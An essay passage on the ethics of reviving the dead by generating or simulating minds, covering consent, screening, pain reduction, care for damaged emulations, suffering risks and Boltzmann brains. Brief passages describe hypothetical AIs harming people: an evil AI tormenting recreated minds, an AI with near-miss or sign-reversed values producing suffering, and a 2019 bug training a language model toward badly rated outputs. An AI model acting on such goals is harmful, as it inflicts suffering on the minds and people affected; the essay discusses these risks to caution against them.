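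There were two brains before the women forgot the cup, and there are two afterwards. The only change is that each Alice can now regard both brains as hers. Forgetting can make a person's prospects look better by this accounting, but it changes the amount of suffering only if the memory itself was painful.

Turchin's third patch is more promising. Bob, who knows only that his dead friend was called Smith or Simpson, flips a quantum coin to decide which one to create. In another universe, identical except for the friend's name, a copy of Bob does the same. The two Bobs can't communicate, but because they are identical, each can assume the other will make the same choice. Turchin calls this acausal cooperation.

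| | Friend who died | Smith created | Simpson created |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's universe | Smith, measure 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The other Bob's universe | Simpson, measure 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Total created** | | **1** | **1** |

Each friend ends up with as much measure as he had before he died, although half of it is in the wrong universe. As in Perry's scheme, neither Bob can tell whether he has the right friend. Turchin thinks the method could also work without quantum branching if the universe is large enough to contain the other Bobs. If there are no other universes of any kind, Bob still gets a friend who matches what he remembers.

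The totals match because the coin gives each name a 50% chance and each friend lived in half of the universes. Suppose instead that the friend was Smith in 90 of 100 universes with identical Bobs and Simpson in the other 10, and that each Bob runs his generator once.

| | Universes where he lived | Fair coin | Correct 90:10 generator | Generator with 20% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 90 | 50 | 90 | 72 |
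| Simpson | 10 | 50 | 10 | 8 |
| Smitt, who never lived | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The fair coin restores only 50 of the 90 Smiths and produces five times as many Simpsons as there ever were. A fifth of the time, the last generator produces Smitt, the damaged version of Smith, whom no Bob has lost. In general, if a share r of the friends who died were a particular person, the generator must produce that person with probability r. Any probability it gives to people who never lived leaves less for those who did.

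Bob could get the right proportions for surnames from an old telephone directory. He has no such source for his friend's private thoughts, and Perry's scheme has the same problem. Simulating lives, as in Turchin's fourth patch, would produce people in the right proportions if the simulation started from the right conditions and followed the right laws. But every correction that steers it towards a known event could change those proportions.

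Some Bobs may also defect, leaving the work to the others. If 10 of the 100 defect, the remaining 90 have to run about 1.1 generators each on average to compensate. Turchin suggests that Bobs with more resources could run the extra generators if they knew the rate of defection.

Even perfect cooperation restores measure without reducing suffering. If 100 Bobs each run the template from our earlier example once, the expected total is 100 units of suffering, whether or not the right people come back. Cooperation may increase that total, because Bobs who would otherwise have seen no point in running the generator now have a reason to. Turchin's arrangement also requires each Bob to leave the resulting mind switched on and treat it well. If the mind is Smitt, and Smitt is in pain that nobody knows how to relieve, keeping the agreement prolongs his suffering.

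## Choosing safeguards, or not creating the minds

Not running a generator is the only safeguard that protects every mind it might have damaged, so anyone who wants to run one has to explain why those minds should exist. Turchin discusses a common objection to reviving the dead by simulating the past, which is that a utilitarian would do better to create new, healthy people. According to this objection, the simulation would use a lot of resources and add to the suffering in the world, and the revived people would fit so badly into the future that most of their traits would need correcting, which would take still more resources.

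Turchin replies that we do not treat the living this way. Society looks after people who are disabled or terminally ill, although paying surrogate mothers to have healthy babies would be much cheaper. He also appeals to the bonds between particular people, and to Fedorov's view that we owe resurrection to our ancestors. If Alice came back alone, she would be lonely, and she would have the same duty to her own dead parents. Turchin applies this reasoning to each person brought back, and concludes that everyone who has ever lived should return, and maybe animals too.

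The comparison with patients is limited because a patient without care gets worse, whereas a dead person whom nobody revives is not in pain. Alice's death may still have deprived her of something, and if a copy of her would be her, reviving her could restore some of it. But that is a reason to revive her only if she would have a good life, and being able to care for her if she suffers does not justify causing the suffering.

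Reconstructing each person's parents in turn would also require engineers to largely invent many of Alice's ancestors. She has up to 1,024 of them ten generations back, or about 250 to 300 years ago. It would be easier to cure her loneliness by introducing her to living people.

A commenter on *AI Reading Group Thoughts (2/?)*, a blog post about rebuilding people from records, argues that a system that can reconstruct people could use its resources for many other things, some of which might be more valuable even to the people it could have reconstructed. Alice, for example, might have preferred a cure for the disease that killed her, to spare her grandchildren.

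The case for new people is also incomplete, because it assumes that engineers know how to make healthy ones. If the same budget buys either 100 reconstructions, 10% of them miserable, or 1,000 new minds, 2% of them miserable, choosing the new minds doubles the number of miserable people from 10 to 20. It also raises the number who aren't miserable from 90 to 980, so the choice depends on how much weight one gives to suffering.

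A defender of random generation could say that a damaged mind has no grounds for complaint, because a generator without the fault would have produced somebody else. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. The defence has some force if the mind's life is worth living, but none if it is in constant pain. Parents also risk creating someone whose life will be terrible, and most people think they may take that risk. But parents can learn the odds from billions of earlier births and can usually tell when a baby is in distress, while engineers with a new generator would know very little about the odds or about whether a mind it produced was in distress.

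Developers who decide not to create minds can still create them unintentionally. In *Nonperson Predicates*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky warns that an AI trying to predict people accurately may form models of them detailed enough to be people. It might consider trillions of these models, each of which would die when the evidence disproved it. The AI's operators would see only its predictions, so they would have to inspect the underlying calculations to find out what had happened.

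### Consent to revival

For minds made from a template, Turchin suggests including a setting for whether the person wants to be revived. The generator would never run a mind whose setting was "false".

Discarding such minds is different from changing the setting. Suppose 300 of 1,000 candidates do not want to exist. If the engineers discard them, the 700 people who wake up all wanted to. If the engineers switch the setting to "true" instead, all 1,000 wake up and say they are glad, 300 of them only because the engineers edited them. An auditor could not tell the difference from interviews and would need to compare the files from before and after screening.

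Some people who really lived may have refused in advance to be revived. Turchin would replace them in the simulation of history with non-player characters, which act a part without having a mind. This is easy for a passer-by, but a stand-in for Alice's mother would have to comfort her and argue with her for years. A crude stand-in would change how Alice grew up, but an accurate one might be a person, and then the project would have revived her mother against her wishes. Asking the stand-in whether it has a mind would not settle the matter, because, as Yudkowsky points out, a model good enough to predict him would say that it was him and that it seemed to have experiences.

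Most of the dead left no instructions about revival. Doctors treat unconscious accident victims assuming they would agree, but doctors usually know what the treatment is likely to do. Alice might welcome revival in good health and still refuse it if it carried a one-in-ten chance of permanent pain.

People alive now could leave conditions for their reconstruction instead of a simple yes or no. In the discussion of *AI Reading Group Thoughts (2/?)*, one commenter says that each person should decide which traits a reconstruction has to preserve. Another doubts that records could restore his memory of the faces he saw at the gym the day before, and the post's author would accept losing memories like that. But nobody can foresee every fault. A reconstruction could meet all of Alice's conditions and still be afraid of daylight, which the engineers would discover only after waking her.

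Some people ended their own lives or grew tired of living. Turchin expects that most of their problems, such as humiliation or intense pain, could be solved. For extreme cases, he suggests splitting the person into two personalities, one with the parts that want to live and the other with the parts that want to disappear, and then switching off the second.

A surgeon may not override a patient's refusal just because part of the patient was tempted to agree. The refusal already takes that temptation into account. Splitting the mind also assumes that its parts separate cleanly, but the same memories and judgement may lie behind both wishes. The personality that wants to disappear could be a person too, created only to be switched off, and the one that remains may not be the person who died. Worse, the procedure could be used to find a willing part in almost anybody. A project that never let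 a refusal stand would not really be asking for consent.

Turchin also argues that refusing reconstruction out of fear of a hostile AI is self-defeating, because only a kind AI would honor the refusal, and that such a refusal should not be taken literally. Even if this is right, it gives no reason to override someone who refused because one life was enough.

The many-worlds interpretation complicates consent, because the same person may have agreed to be revived in one branch and refused in another. Suppose Alice's instructions are lost, and that across 100 universes with identical Bobs, she had agreed in 60 and refused in 40. If the Bobs fill in the missing instructions in the same proportions, 40 of them revive an unwilling Alice. If they discard the unwilling Alices before running them, all 60 willing Alices return and 40 Bobs revive no one. If those 40 Bobs keep trying until they each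 get a willing Alice, there will be 100 willing Alices, although only 60 originally existed.

Respecting refusals is therefore compatible with cooperation between universes, provided some Bobs accept going without. But one Alice cannot consent for another. Even someone who thinks exact copies are interchangeable should accept this, because an Alice who agreed is not an exact copy of one who refused. Turchin adds that some branches will have ethics more favourable to resurrection. That may be true, but we are not entitled to ignore a refusal because others would.

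### Screening before running

A project could generate a huge number of files and run only the one it wants, instead of building the right mind directly. Jorge Luis Borges imagined a library that contains every possible book of a certain length. It holds every masterpiece that fits, but a reader must already know what a masterpiece says to tell the right copy from all those that differ by a word.

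A library of every possible three-bit file has eight files. Three yes-or-no questions ("Is the first bit a 1?" and so on) identify any one of them, and the answers give the file's bits in order. Finding Smith's file of 10¹⁵ bits this way takes 10¹⁵ answers, and anyone who had them could write the file without searching the library.

A better-designed test might use fewer questions, since many facts about Smith follow from others. But a test that only Smith's file can pass, combined with an instruction to try every file, completely describes that file, so the test cannot be much shorter than the file's shortest description. Engineers can search for a mind instead of designing one, but they cannot use the search to recover information about Smith that nobody has.

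Screening for health can require far less information than singling out one file, because many files may pass. A test that half the candidates pass narrows the choice as much as one yes-or-no answer, and a test that one in ten passes narrows it as much as about 3.3 such answers. Since random bits almost never produce a mind, screening is useful only once a template or a good set of records has supplied most of the information needed to produce one.

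Checking a file's format removes only files that don't encode minds, which would not have suffered anyway. Checking for a pain circuit that is always active, or for two memories that cannot both be true, would be more useful. These checks would still miss faults that nobody has thought of, unless those faults leave visible signs.

*AI Reading Group Thoughts (2/?)* discusses how closely the features of a mind might be connected. In some Pokémon games, a player can tell from a monster's speed whether it is the rare "shiny" kind. If human minds have many odd connections like this, a few facts about a mind could rule out many hidden faults. But private features, such as memories of dreams the person never discussed, may vary independently of everything a test can measure.

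Even a good test lets some damaged minds through. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 working minds would be in constant pain, and that a test rejects 90 of them along with 45 of the 900 healthy ones. Of the 865 that pass, 10 are in pain. If the project screens a million candidates, about 10,000 minds in pain will pass. The engineers could discover that this had happened only by examining a sample in some other way. Adjusting the template until more minds passed would also weaken the test, because the changes might remove the sign of pain that the test detects but not the pain itself.

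Running each candidate for one minute would catch more faults. If the engineers recognised all 100 minds in pain and stopped them, those minds would suffer for 100 minutes in total, compared with 1,000 years if each ran for ten years. But the trial itself creates the damaged minds, so somebody has to look after them, and it misses any fault that takes longer than a minute to appear.

Drafts would be safer to run if engineers could show that the drafts were not people. Yudkowsky proposes a test called a nonperson predicate, which returns 1 for every person and either 0 or 1 for anything else, such as a spreadsheet. A result of 0 therefore means that the thing is definitely not a person. A test that always returned 1 would meet this definition but be useless, and Yudkowsky admits that he has no nontrivial one.

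He would accept a 0 from any one of several such tests. This clears more harmless programs, but it also lets a single faulty test clear a person. If each of ten independent tests wrongly clears one person in 1,000, together they clear about one in 100. Such a mistake could last a long time, because the engineers would have little reason to look for suffering in a program that had passed.

### Reducing pain in a simulated past

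Simulating someone's life repeats its pain. In *Why Make a Matrix?*, Bostrom (2005) asks how the makers of a simulated world could justify deceiving its inhabitants and exposing them to all the cruelty and suffering we see around us. In Turchin's proposal, the makers would offer the simulated people an afterlife in return. He accepts that an exact copy would have to go through all the original's suffering, and that not everybody would want this even in exchange for immortality. Consent is also harder to get than this suggests, because Alice might agree at 80, but the simulated six-year-old who breaks her arm has not agreed.

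Turchin suggests switching off subjective experience when pain rises above a threshold, and approximating the pain's effects on the person's mind. He would set the threshold at a level most people never reach, such as the pain of burning to death, so that switching off experience would not affect most people's identity.

A threshold this high does not prevent most suffering. On the scale we used for expected suffering, an hour at intensity 10 adds about 0.4 units, while five years of depression at intensity 3 add almost 5,500. For someone who went through both, removing everything above intensity 9 would reduce the total by less than 0.01%. People who think no amount of milder suffering is as bad as the worst kind would see much more value in removing it.

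Turchin also suggests skipping a painful episode and drawing its outcome at random. For example, someone may have decided after a night of toothache whether to pay for an implant, leaving no record of the choice. Simulating the night would make the choice easy to predict, but the simulated person would feel the toothache. The AI could instead leave out the night and generate the choice at random.

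To illustrate this trade with invented numbers, suppose that 70% of people in Alice's position would have paid and that a full simulation predicts the real choice 95% of the time. The last column assumes that her life contains 20 independent episodes like this one.

| Treatment of the night | Pain felt | Chance of matching the real choice | Chance of matching all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulate it in full | A whole night | 95% | 36% |
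| Skip it and toss a fair coin | None | 50% | 1 in a million |
| Skip it and draw with 70:30 odds | None | 58% | 1 in 54,000 |
| Skip it and always choose the implant | None | 70% | 1 in 1,250 |

For someone reviving a single Alice, always choosing the implant is the most accurate way to skip the night. But for restoring every version of her across many branches, the 70:30 draw is better, because always choosing the implant leaves out all the Alices who said no. If a dentist's bill survives, the AI doesn't need the draw and can write the implant into her life.

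The night also produced more than the choice. Alice may have become afraid of dentists, or had a conversation at three in the morning that changed her marriage. She will also expect to remember the night. The AI can either leave a gap in her memory or give her a memory of pain that nobody felt, which deceives her and may be unpleasant to recall.

Skipping pain probably changes a person least when the pain is brief. Kelsey, one of the people in *AI Reading Group Thoughts (2/?)*, once got hydrogen peroxide in her eye. She thinks that during the worst of it her experience was much like anybody else's in extreme eye pain, and that she went back to being Kelsey when the pain receded. Years of grief or illness are different, because much of what a person becomes may depend on them. A threshold based on intensity would therefore remove some of the pain that can be skipped with the least change to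 the person, while keeping much of the pain that lasts longest.

It may be impossible to remove an experience and keep all of its effects. Turchin recognises part of this problem, noting that an AI that could predict a person's later states without simulating them would not need to simulate humanity at all. To get the effects exactly right, the AI might have to calculate everything that the brain in pain would have done. If the right internal organisation is enough for experience, that calculation would itself produce the pain. Yudkowsky responds to the objection that a model full of abstractions would not be conscious by saying that nobody knows this.

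If experience depends on something else, it might be possible to switch it off separately, but nobody knows how. Medical examples give little reason for optimism. A general anaesthetic prevents pain, but it also prevents the patient from learning anything from the operation, and the people with pain asymbolia who did not mind pain also failed to protect themselves from it. A rough summary, such as "slept badly and now fears dentists", avoids the problem but is less accurate.

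Erasing the effects of suffering afterwards is no substitute for preventing it. In the first case in *an ethical puzzle about brain emulation*, someone seizes John Smith, tortures him, and then restores his mind and body as though nothing had happened. The author is fairly sure that this is morally problematic, which seems right. If a project had simulated the toothache in full and then deleted the memory, Alice would still have felt the pain.

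In the second case, a computer repeatedly runs a ten-second simulation of Smith's brain under torture. A project could accidentally do something similar if it had to restart history many times to reach a known event. If the AI saved the results of the toothache the first time, it could at least load them on later attempts instead of recalculating the night.

If the blunting failed, the simulated people would be unable to tell us. The AI steers them towards what the records show, so they will scream or stay silent as the original people did, whether or not they are in pain. The engineers would have to monitor the simulated brains directly, and a monitor that underestimated the intensity of pain would show everything as below the threshold.

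### Caring for a damaged mind

Pausing a damaged mind is the quickest way to stop its suffering. It is less clearly right to pause a mind that has gaps in its memory but is enjoying itself. BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* asks whether emulations could demand a right to be run from time to time, and a contented mind would have a strong claim to such a right.

Pausing fails as a safeguard if nobody returns to the paused mind. The company may close or the staff may move on, and nothing about a stored file alerts anyone that it has been forgotten. Every paused mind therefore needs a review date and a person responsible for it, so that a missed date shows that something has gone wrong.

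Before repairing a mind, engineers should find out what it wants. Sandberg told Live Science that we might start to learn something philosophically relevant once we could ask a human emulation whether it was conscious and in pain. But he warns in Gizmodo that an emulation may be unable to express its wishes. If a mind cannot answer, it seems best to start with the repair that changes it least, such as suppressing a faulty pain signal before altering its memories or character.

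Waiting for a mind to recover may sometimes be better than editing it. Kelsey suggests that a copy built from a brain's wiring, with guesses for everything else, might be like "you during a weird dream" or a drug trip, which people recover from. The copy would recover from a temporary chemical imbalance but not from a missing brain region. If it were no better after a few days, that would be evidence against expecting recovery.

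Restoring an earlier backup is the simplest repair. Sandberg describes it as a partial death, because the emulation loses the memories it formed after the backup, and he thinks this may be less bad than an ordinary death. Restoring works for damage that happened after the backup, such as damage from a computer virus, but not for a fault in the original scan, because every backup has it too.

A mind made at random has no healthy original to restore. Suppose it grieves for a child who never existed. Deleting its memories of the child would end the grief, but it would also remove the person it loves most. Telling it the truth would not change its character but might make the grief worse. If the mind understands the choice, it should probably decide, even though the damage has shaped what it wants.

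A series of small repairs can replace someone without any single repair seeming drastic. If each of ten repairs rewrites a tenth of the remaining original memories, only 35% are left at the end. Engineers should therefore compare the mind with its first version, not only the previous one. They should also keep using the measures of pain that led them to intervene, because a repair that stops a mind from complaining may have damaged its ability to complain rather than relieved its pain. Testing repairs on copies protects the original, but each running copy may also be able to suffer.

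Some minds will need care for as long as they run. If each of 1,000 reconstructions has an independent 1% chance of needing it, a project can set aside enough money for ten or twenty patients. If there is instead a 1% chance that all 1,000 share a fault that requires care, the expected number of patients is still ten, but there is a 99% chance that the project won't need the money and a 1% chance that it will have far too little. Starting with a few minds and waiting before making more would reveal some shared faults while the project could still afford to care for every mind it had made.

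Suffering alone does not justify deleting a mind that nobody can cure, since pausing it also stops the suffering. The case for deletion is stronger if the mind understands its situation and consistently asks to be deleted, or if nobody can keep the file away from people who would run it and hurt it. Someone outside the project should examine the case first, because deletion is the only decision that leaves no mind to ask whether it was a mistake.

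## What follows for suffering risks in general

People can pause, repair and care for damaged minds when there are only a few and somebody is responsible for each, but a suffering risk (s-risk) involves far too much suffering to deal with one mind at a time. *A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) sorts these risks by how they come about. An incidental s-risk is a side effect of pursuing some other goal, much as suffering on factory farms is a side effect of producing cheap meat. An agential s-risk is deliberate, for example because somebody enjoys cruelty or wants revenge. A natural s-risk can arise without a powerful agent, as it would if suffering like that of wild animals were common on many planets.

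A company that mass-produced faulty template minds would create an incidental s-risk, because the miserable people would be a by-product of its attempt to make healthy ones. Simulating history could also create one. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* describes future civilisations that simulate the evolution of life elsewhere to predict how aliens might behave. If the simulations were detailed enough to contain sentient beings, many generations of them would suffer, and the researchers might leave the suffering in to keep the results accurate.

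Hostile revival would cause suffering deliberately. In *Back to the Future*, Turchin imagines an evil AI that fills files with quantum random bits, checks whether each file describes a mind, and puts any mind it finds in the conditions that mind would most dislike. Turchin argues that destroying all records of yourself would not protect you, since the AI would recreate every possible person anyway. This is true only if everything possible exists somewhere. In a single world, an AI that relied on random bits would almost certainly never find anybody, so to torment Alice it would need her records or her preserved brain. Destroying them would protect her but would also prevent anyone kind from reviving her.

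Boltzmann brains are a natural suffering risk unless somebody causes there to be more of them. The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions the unlikely possibility that an AI could enlarge the universe or make it last longer, which might increase the suffering of Boltzmann brains. That would be an incidental risk, which is also how Baumann classifies people spreading wild animals to other planets.

Baumann worries less about natural s-risks than about the other two kinds, partly because we have seen no sign of alien life. That is a good reason to doubt that suffering animals are common in the universe today, but it isn't evidence about brains that might form long after the last star has died. Baumann also sets aside suffering that nobody can influence, calling it "lamentable but not worth our attention or effort".

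### Whether a risk to everybody is an s-risk

Turchin's claim that a random generator creates s-risks for everybody refers to the number of people in danger. Whether something counts as an s-risk depends on the amount of suffering, which according to Baumann must exceed present suffering by several orders of magnitude.

Suppose each of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived suffered 10,000 units on the scale we used earlier, equivalent to about 27 years at intensity 1. Human history would then contain 10¹⁵ units of suffering, and including animals would raise the total considerably. If someone made one damaged copy of each of these people, and every copy suffered at intensity 2 for ten days, the total would be 2 × 10¹² units. This would harm everybody, assuming the copies are the people they copy, but it would add only 0.2% to the suffering in human history.

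If the same copies each ran for a million years, they would suffer about 7 × 10¹⁹ units, or roughly 70,000 times the suffering in all of human history. Unlike a biological person, a mind in a computer might suffer for that long. How long minds run can therefore matter more than how many people they resemble.

Even this might not be an s-risk under the Center on Long-Term Risk's definition, which is relative to the future suffering we could affect. If other sources were likely to produce 10²⁵ units, the damaged copies would add less than one part in 100,000.

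A project can cause an s-risk even if most of the minds it makes are happy. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, distinguish an astronomical suffering outcome, in which even a small fraction of the population suffers more than everyone in Earth's history, from a net suffering outcome, in which unhappy lives outnumber happy ones. If a template produced 10²⁰ people and 1% of them were miserable, 10¹⁸ people would be miserable. Sotala and Gloor expect that a classical utilitarian might accept this for the sake of so many happy lives, though many other people would not.

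Turchin gives a second reason to fear for everybody. If everything possible exists, then for any person there is some universe in which an AI tortures them. The harm is then certain, but not necessarily large when weighted by measure. Turchin assumes that evil AIs are very rare, and argues that if they controlled most observers, most people would be in agony now. Turchin admits that this argument rules out 99% of observers being in hell, but not 50%.

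### Near misses

The comparison of generators suggested that raw random bits are almost harmless because they are so far from describing a mind. A template produces more suffering because it comes closer. But if engineers keep improving the template, the suffering should eventually fall again. The invented figures below show how this could happen.

| Generator | Outputs that are minds | Minds that are miserable | Miserable minds per 1,000 outputs |
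|---|---|---|---|
| Raw bits | practically 0 | 90% | practically 0 |
| First template | 10% | 60% | 60 |
| Second template | 60% | 30% | 180 |
| Third template | 96% | 5% | 48 |
| Fourth template | 99% | 0.1% | 1 |

The second template is better than the first by engineering standards, since it produces more minds and a smaller share of them are miserable. But it also produces three times as many miserable minds. A project that ran out of money at this point and sold what it had would do more harm than one that had failed completely. A project that intended to reach the fourth template would do best to run as few outputs as possible from the second.

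In an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik makes a similar argument about AI. An AI that developers have almost succeeded in giving human values might fill the universe with creatures like us, whereas an AI that cares only about making paperclips has no reason to. Tomasik compares the risk of such near misses to a Laffer curve, which shows tax revenue rising and then falling as the tax rate increases. The risk is close to zero if nobody tries to give AI human values, zero if they succeed perfectly, and highest somewhere in between.

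One of Tomasik's two examples closely matches the template. People ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures, but its model of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it creates slightly abnormal brains prone to severe mental illness. As with the second template, the suffering is a side effect of getting most things right, but not all.

Perry and Turchin both consider reviving animals, but the same example gives a reason for caution. A cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so Tomasik roughly estimates that a computer could simulate 28 cows with the computing power needed for one person. Someone who thinks a cow's suffering matters more than 1/28 as much as a person's should expect a universe of faulty cows to be worse than a universe of faulty people. Concern for animals could therefore make this kind of near miss worse, although it makes many other futures better.

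Tomasik's other example is an AI that has a perfect description of what people value but minimises it because of a single wrong sign. A similar mistake happened in 2016, when a member of Hillary Clinton's campaign staff meant to call a fraudulent email illegitimate but wrote "legitimate". The mistake gave hackers access to the campaign chairman's account, whereas a reply of gibberish would have done no harm. DiGiovanni describes an AI case from 2019, in which OpenAI researchers tried to train a language model to avoid outputs that people rated badly, but a bug trained it to produce them.

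If a sign error reverses an AI's goal, the AI tries to produce suffering and uses all its abilities to make things as bad as possible. A random generator has no equivalent error. When a bit in a brain file is wrong, the mind may be unharmed, and nothing searches for the worst way to use the error. A near miss by a generator is still dangerous, because the resulting mind can suffer.

A generator that misses completely produces garbage, but an AI whose values miss completely, such as one that cares only about paperclips, could still create minds that suffer if they were useful for making paperclips. Tomasik says it is not obvious that near misses are worse overall. An AI with slightly wrong values might at least avoid causing the worst kinds of agony, while the paperclip AI would have no inhibition against it.

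Tomasik also calculates when opposing suffering could backfire. In his example, the future will contain one unit of suffering by default but could contain a million. An AI that tries to prevent suffering can prevent at most one unit, while one with a reversed goal would add almost a million. If the chance of reversal is more than about one in a million, trying to build the first AI does more harm than good on average. Tomasik calls this calculation simplistic and doubts that it makes concern for suffering harmful in general. But the calculation is a reason to be careful about giving a powerful AI a detailed account of what hurts.

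### Whether Boltzmann brains occur

A Boltzmann brain is far less likely to form in a given place and time than a random file is to describe Smith. No laboratory can make enough random files to produce a description of Smith by accident, but the universe may last long enough for any number of chances to form a Boltzmann brain.

In *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, Carroll (2017) gives two conditions for the Boltzmann brain problem: the universe must last much longer than 10 to the power of 10⁶⁶ years, and it must undergo random fluctuations that could create conscious observers. The standard model of cosmology arguably meets both. In this model, empty space has a constant energy that makes the universe expand faster and faster. Matter thins out until space is almost empty, but space never cools to absolute zero. Maggiani, in *Effective Realism and the Problem of Boltzmann Brains*, gives its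 final temperature as about 2 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin.

Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements of a system look the same on a large scale, and the probability of a fluctuation falls exponentially with the drop in entropy it requires. Carroll assumes that a working brain needs at least 6 × 10²³ protons and neutrons, or about one gram of matter. At such a low temperature, the energy for one gram has to come from about 10⁶⁶ extremely low-energy particles, so brains form at a rate of about e to the power of −10⁶⁶, where e is roughly 2.7. This rate is so small that it makes no practical difference whether it is per second or per billion years.

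Carroll compares two universes the size of our observable universe. The first ends at about our universe's present age, and the second lasts long enough for its contents to return by chance to an earlier state.

| | Short universe | Long universe |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime in seconds | 10¹⁸ | e to the power of 10¹²² |
| Ordinary observers | 10¹¹ to 10¹²⁴ | 10¹¹ to 10¹²⁴ |
| Boltzmann brains | practically none | about e to the power of 10¹²² |

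The results would hardly change if a brain needed a kilogram of matter instead of a gram, because in almost any such universe Boltzmann brains make up either almost none or almost all of the minds.

*Are there Boltzmann brains in the vacuum?* (Davenport and Olum, 2010) distinguishes two kinds of Boltzmann brain. A nucleated brain is a real object that forms in expanding space and could in principle last. A vacuum brain is only part of the quantum state of empty space. A description of one region of that space by itself gives a small probability to every possible content, including a brain with your present thoughts, but the space as a whole remains an unchanging vacuum.

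Davenport and Olum put the probability of a one-kilogram nucleated brain at about e to the power of −10⁶⁹. They cite the physicist Don Page's calculation of about e to the power of −10⁵⁰ for a vacuum brain that lasts a tenth of a second, long enough for one thought. Vacuum brains would therefore be far more common, if they count as brains.

In Page's formula, the exponent is proportional to how long the brain lasts. A vacuum brain that lasts one second has a probability of about e to the power of −10⁵¹, so for each one there are about e to the power of 9 × 10⁵⁰ that last a tenth of a second. Almost all vacuum brains would last about as briefly as a brain can. If the shortest pain takes a tenth of a second, nearly all their pain would last about that long.

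Davenport and Olum give arguments for and against counting vacuum brains as observers, and find neither choice entirely satisfactory. One argument against is that such a brain can never send a lasting signal, so its thoughts affect nothing. But the same is true of a person in a perfectly sealed box, whom we would still call an observer. If somebody measured the region and found the brain, it would become an ordinary lasting object. We would then have to say either that its earlier thoughts had been real all along, or that the measurement had made them real afterwards.

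They also imagine a computer that simulates a person's thoughts and then runs backwards, erasing everything it did. An electron passes through a plate with two slits, and one of the two paths triggers the computer. Because no trace of the computation remains, the electron still forms the interference pattern that physicists see when nothing has recorded its path. Asking whether the computation took place is then normally as meaningless as asking which slit the electron went through, and physicists have good reason to ignore something that affects nothing else. But if the computation would have been an hour of agony, it is hard to accept that the question has no answer, because pain matters to whoever feels it.

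Reducing Suffering reports a 2014 proposal by Carroll and colleagues that would remove both kinds of brain from the distant future. In the many-worlds interpretation, empty space eventually settles into a state that does not change. A measuring device might find a brain there, but no device is left to make the measurement, so no brain forms. The proposal requires infinitely many independent quantum states. With a finite number, the universe would eventually return close to any earlier state, including ones that contain people.

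The many-worlds interpretation therefore has opposite effects on the two kinds of accidental mind. It guarantees that Almond's device produces every possible file, because the device makes a measurement for each bit. But if Carroll and colleagues are right, many-worlds can prevent brains from forming in empty space, where nothing makes measurements.

Carroll's 2017 paper also argues that we should reject any theory on which most observers are Boltzmann brains, because such a theory is cognitively unstable. If it were true, our memories of telescopes and physics lectures would probably be accidents, so we would have no good reason to believe it.

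This argument is about what we may believe, and a theory can be true even if nobody could have good reason to believe it. Maggiani reports an objection by the philosopher Adam Elga to Carroll's suggestion that we give such theories a probability of practically zero. Suppose people build a system that will create a multitude of deluded observers if a nuclear war ever starts. By Carroll's rule, we should be almost certain that most observers will never be deluded, so building the system would apparently prevent nuclear war. By the same rule, a company that planned to run a trillion minds with invented memories could assure everyone that the plan was almost certain to fail.

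Elga compares the problem to swallowing a pill and then reading on the bottle that it makes people hallucinate the text on pill bottles. Someone in this position should conclude that something is wrong and then ask which explanation was most plausible to begin with, rather than simply believing the label or ignoring it. Elga favours the view that our universe does not contain these brains, even though the evidence seems to show that it does.

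Maggiani attributes the problem to physicists applying the standard model too far into the future. Engineers can treat a steel beam as continuous even though it is made of atoms, as long as they don't use the same equations at the scale of a single atom. The standard model likewise fits what astronomers observe, but they have tested it only over billions of years, whereas Boltzmann brains become common only after something like 10 to the power of 10⁶⁶ years. Maggiani thinks a deeper theory would avoid the problem.

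This seems the most sensible view of the evidence. It leaves the number of Boltzmann brains unknown rather than zero, because the deeper theory might also predict them.

### Adding up an endless supply

If Boltzmann brains keep forming forever and a fixed proportion of them suffer, the total suffering is infinite. Preventing a war or curing a disease would then not change the total.

Tomasik reaches a similar result for simple physical processes, using very long but finite times. Tomasik assumes intelligent life could last up to 10²⁰⁰ years, while a fluctuation might take an estimated 10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10⁵⁶ years to start a new Big Bang. Fluctuations in empty space would continue for all that time. Unless we give them practically no weight, everything that living things ever feel would be a negligible part of the total.

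If infinitely many brains are happy and infinitely many are miserable, the balance between them depends on the order in which we count them. Suppose happy and miserable brains form alternately, and each counts as +1 or −1. Counting them in the order they form gives totals of 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. If we instead repeatedly count one happy brain and then two miserable ones, the total falls without limit, although we still count every brain exactly once. Sotala and Gloor's pan-generational net suffering outcome, in which unhappy lives outnumber happy ones over all of time, therefore has no clear meaning in such a universe.

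Averages may not help either. Davenport and Olum suggest measuring the density of ordinary observers in an infinite universe by counting how many ever exist in a large region that expands with space. This density is finite for ordinary observers, but infinite for Boltzmann brains if the region lasts forever.

A better approach is to compare what would happen if we acted with what would happen if we did not. If a doctor cures a toothache and everything else stays the same, there is one toothache fewer, even if the total amount of suffering is infinite. Loew's argument about chance duplicates complicates this comparison, because a small change today would affect exactly which brains form in the distant future. But the doctor has no reason to think that the new set of brains would be any happier or unhappier than the old one, so the expected difference is still one toothache.

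### Ending the universe to prevent them

This defence of ordinary good deeds does not apply to an action that would change how many Boltzmann brains form. The half-serious proposal to prevent them by ending the universe would use vacuum decay. Space may not be in its lowest energy state, and if a small region fell to a lower one, the change would spread at close to the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

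We don't know whether preventing Boltzmann brains would do more good than harm, because we don't know whether their experiences are mostly bad. The Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges that there could be happy Boltzmann brains too, but suggests that many people would care little about a few seconds of unconnected happiness and a great deal about a few seconds of agony. Someone who agrees doesn't need to know whether the experiences are mostly bad, and so would need a different reason to oppose ending the universe.

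Nobody knows how to trigger vacuum decay, or whether it would prevent Boltzmann brains from forming. Tomasik thinks triggering it might require collisions more than a million times as energetic as those in present particle accelerators. Distant parts of the universe are moving away from us faster than light, so the change would never reach them, and Boltzmann brains could still form there. They might also form in the new vacuum. With infinite suffering at stake either way, even a tiny chance that the new vacuum would be worse makes the expected benefit impossible to calculate.

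Ending the universe would also kill everyone within reach without their consent. Tomasik opposes triggering vacuum decay because it would destroy almost everything most people care about, and he adds that the new vacuum might contain more suffering.

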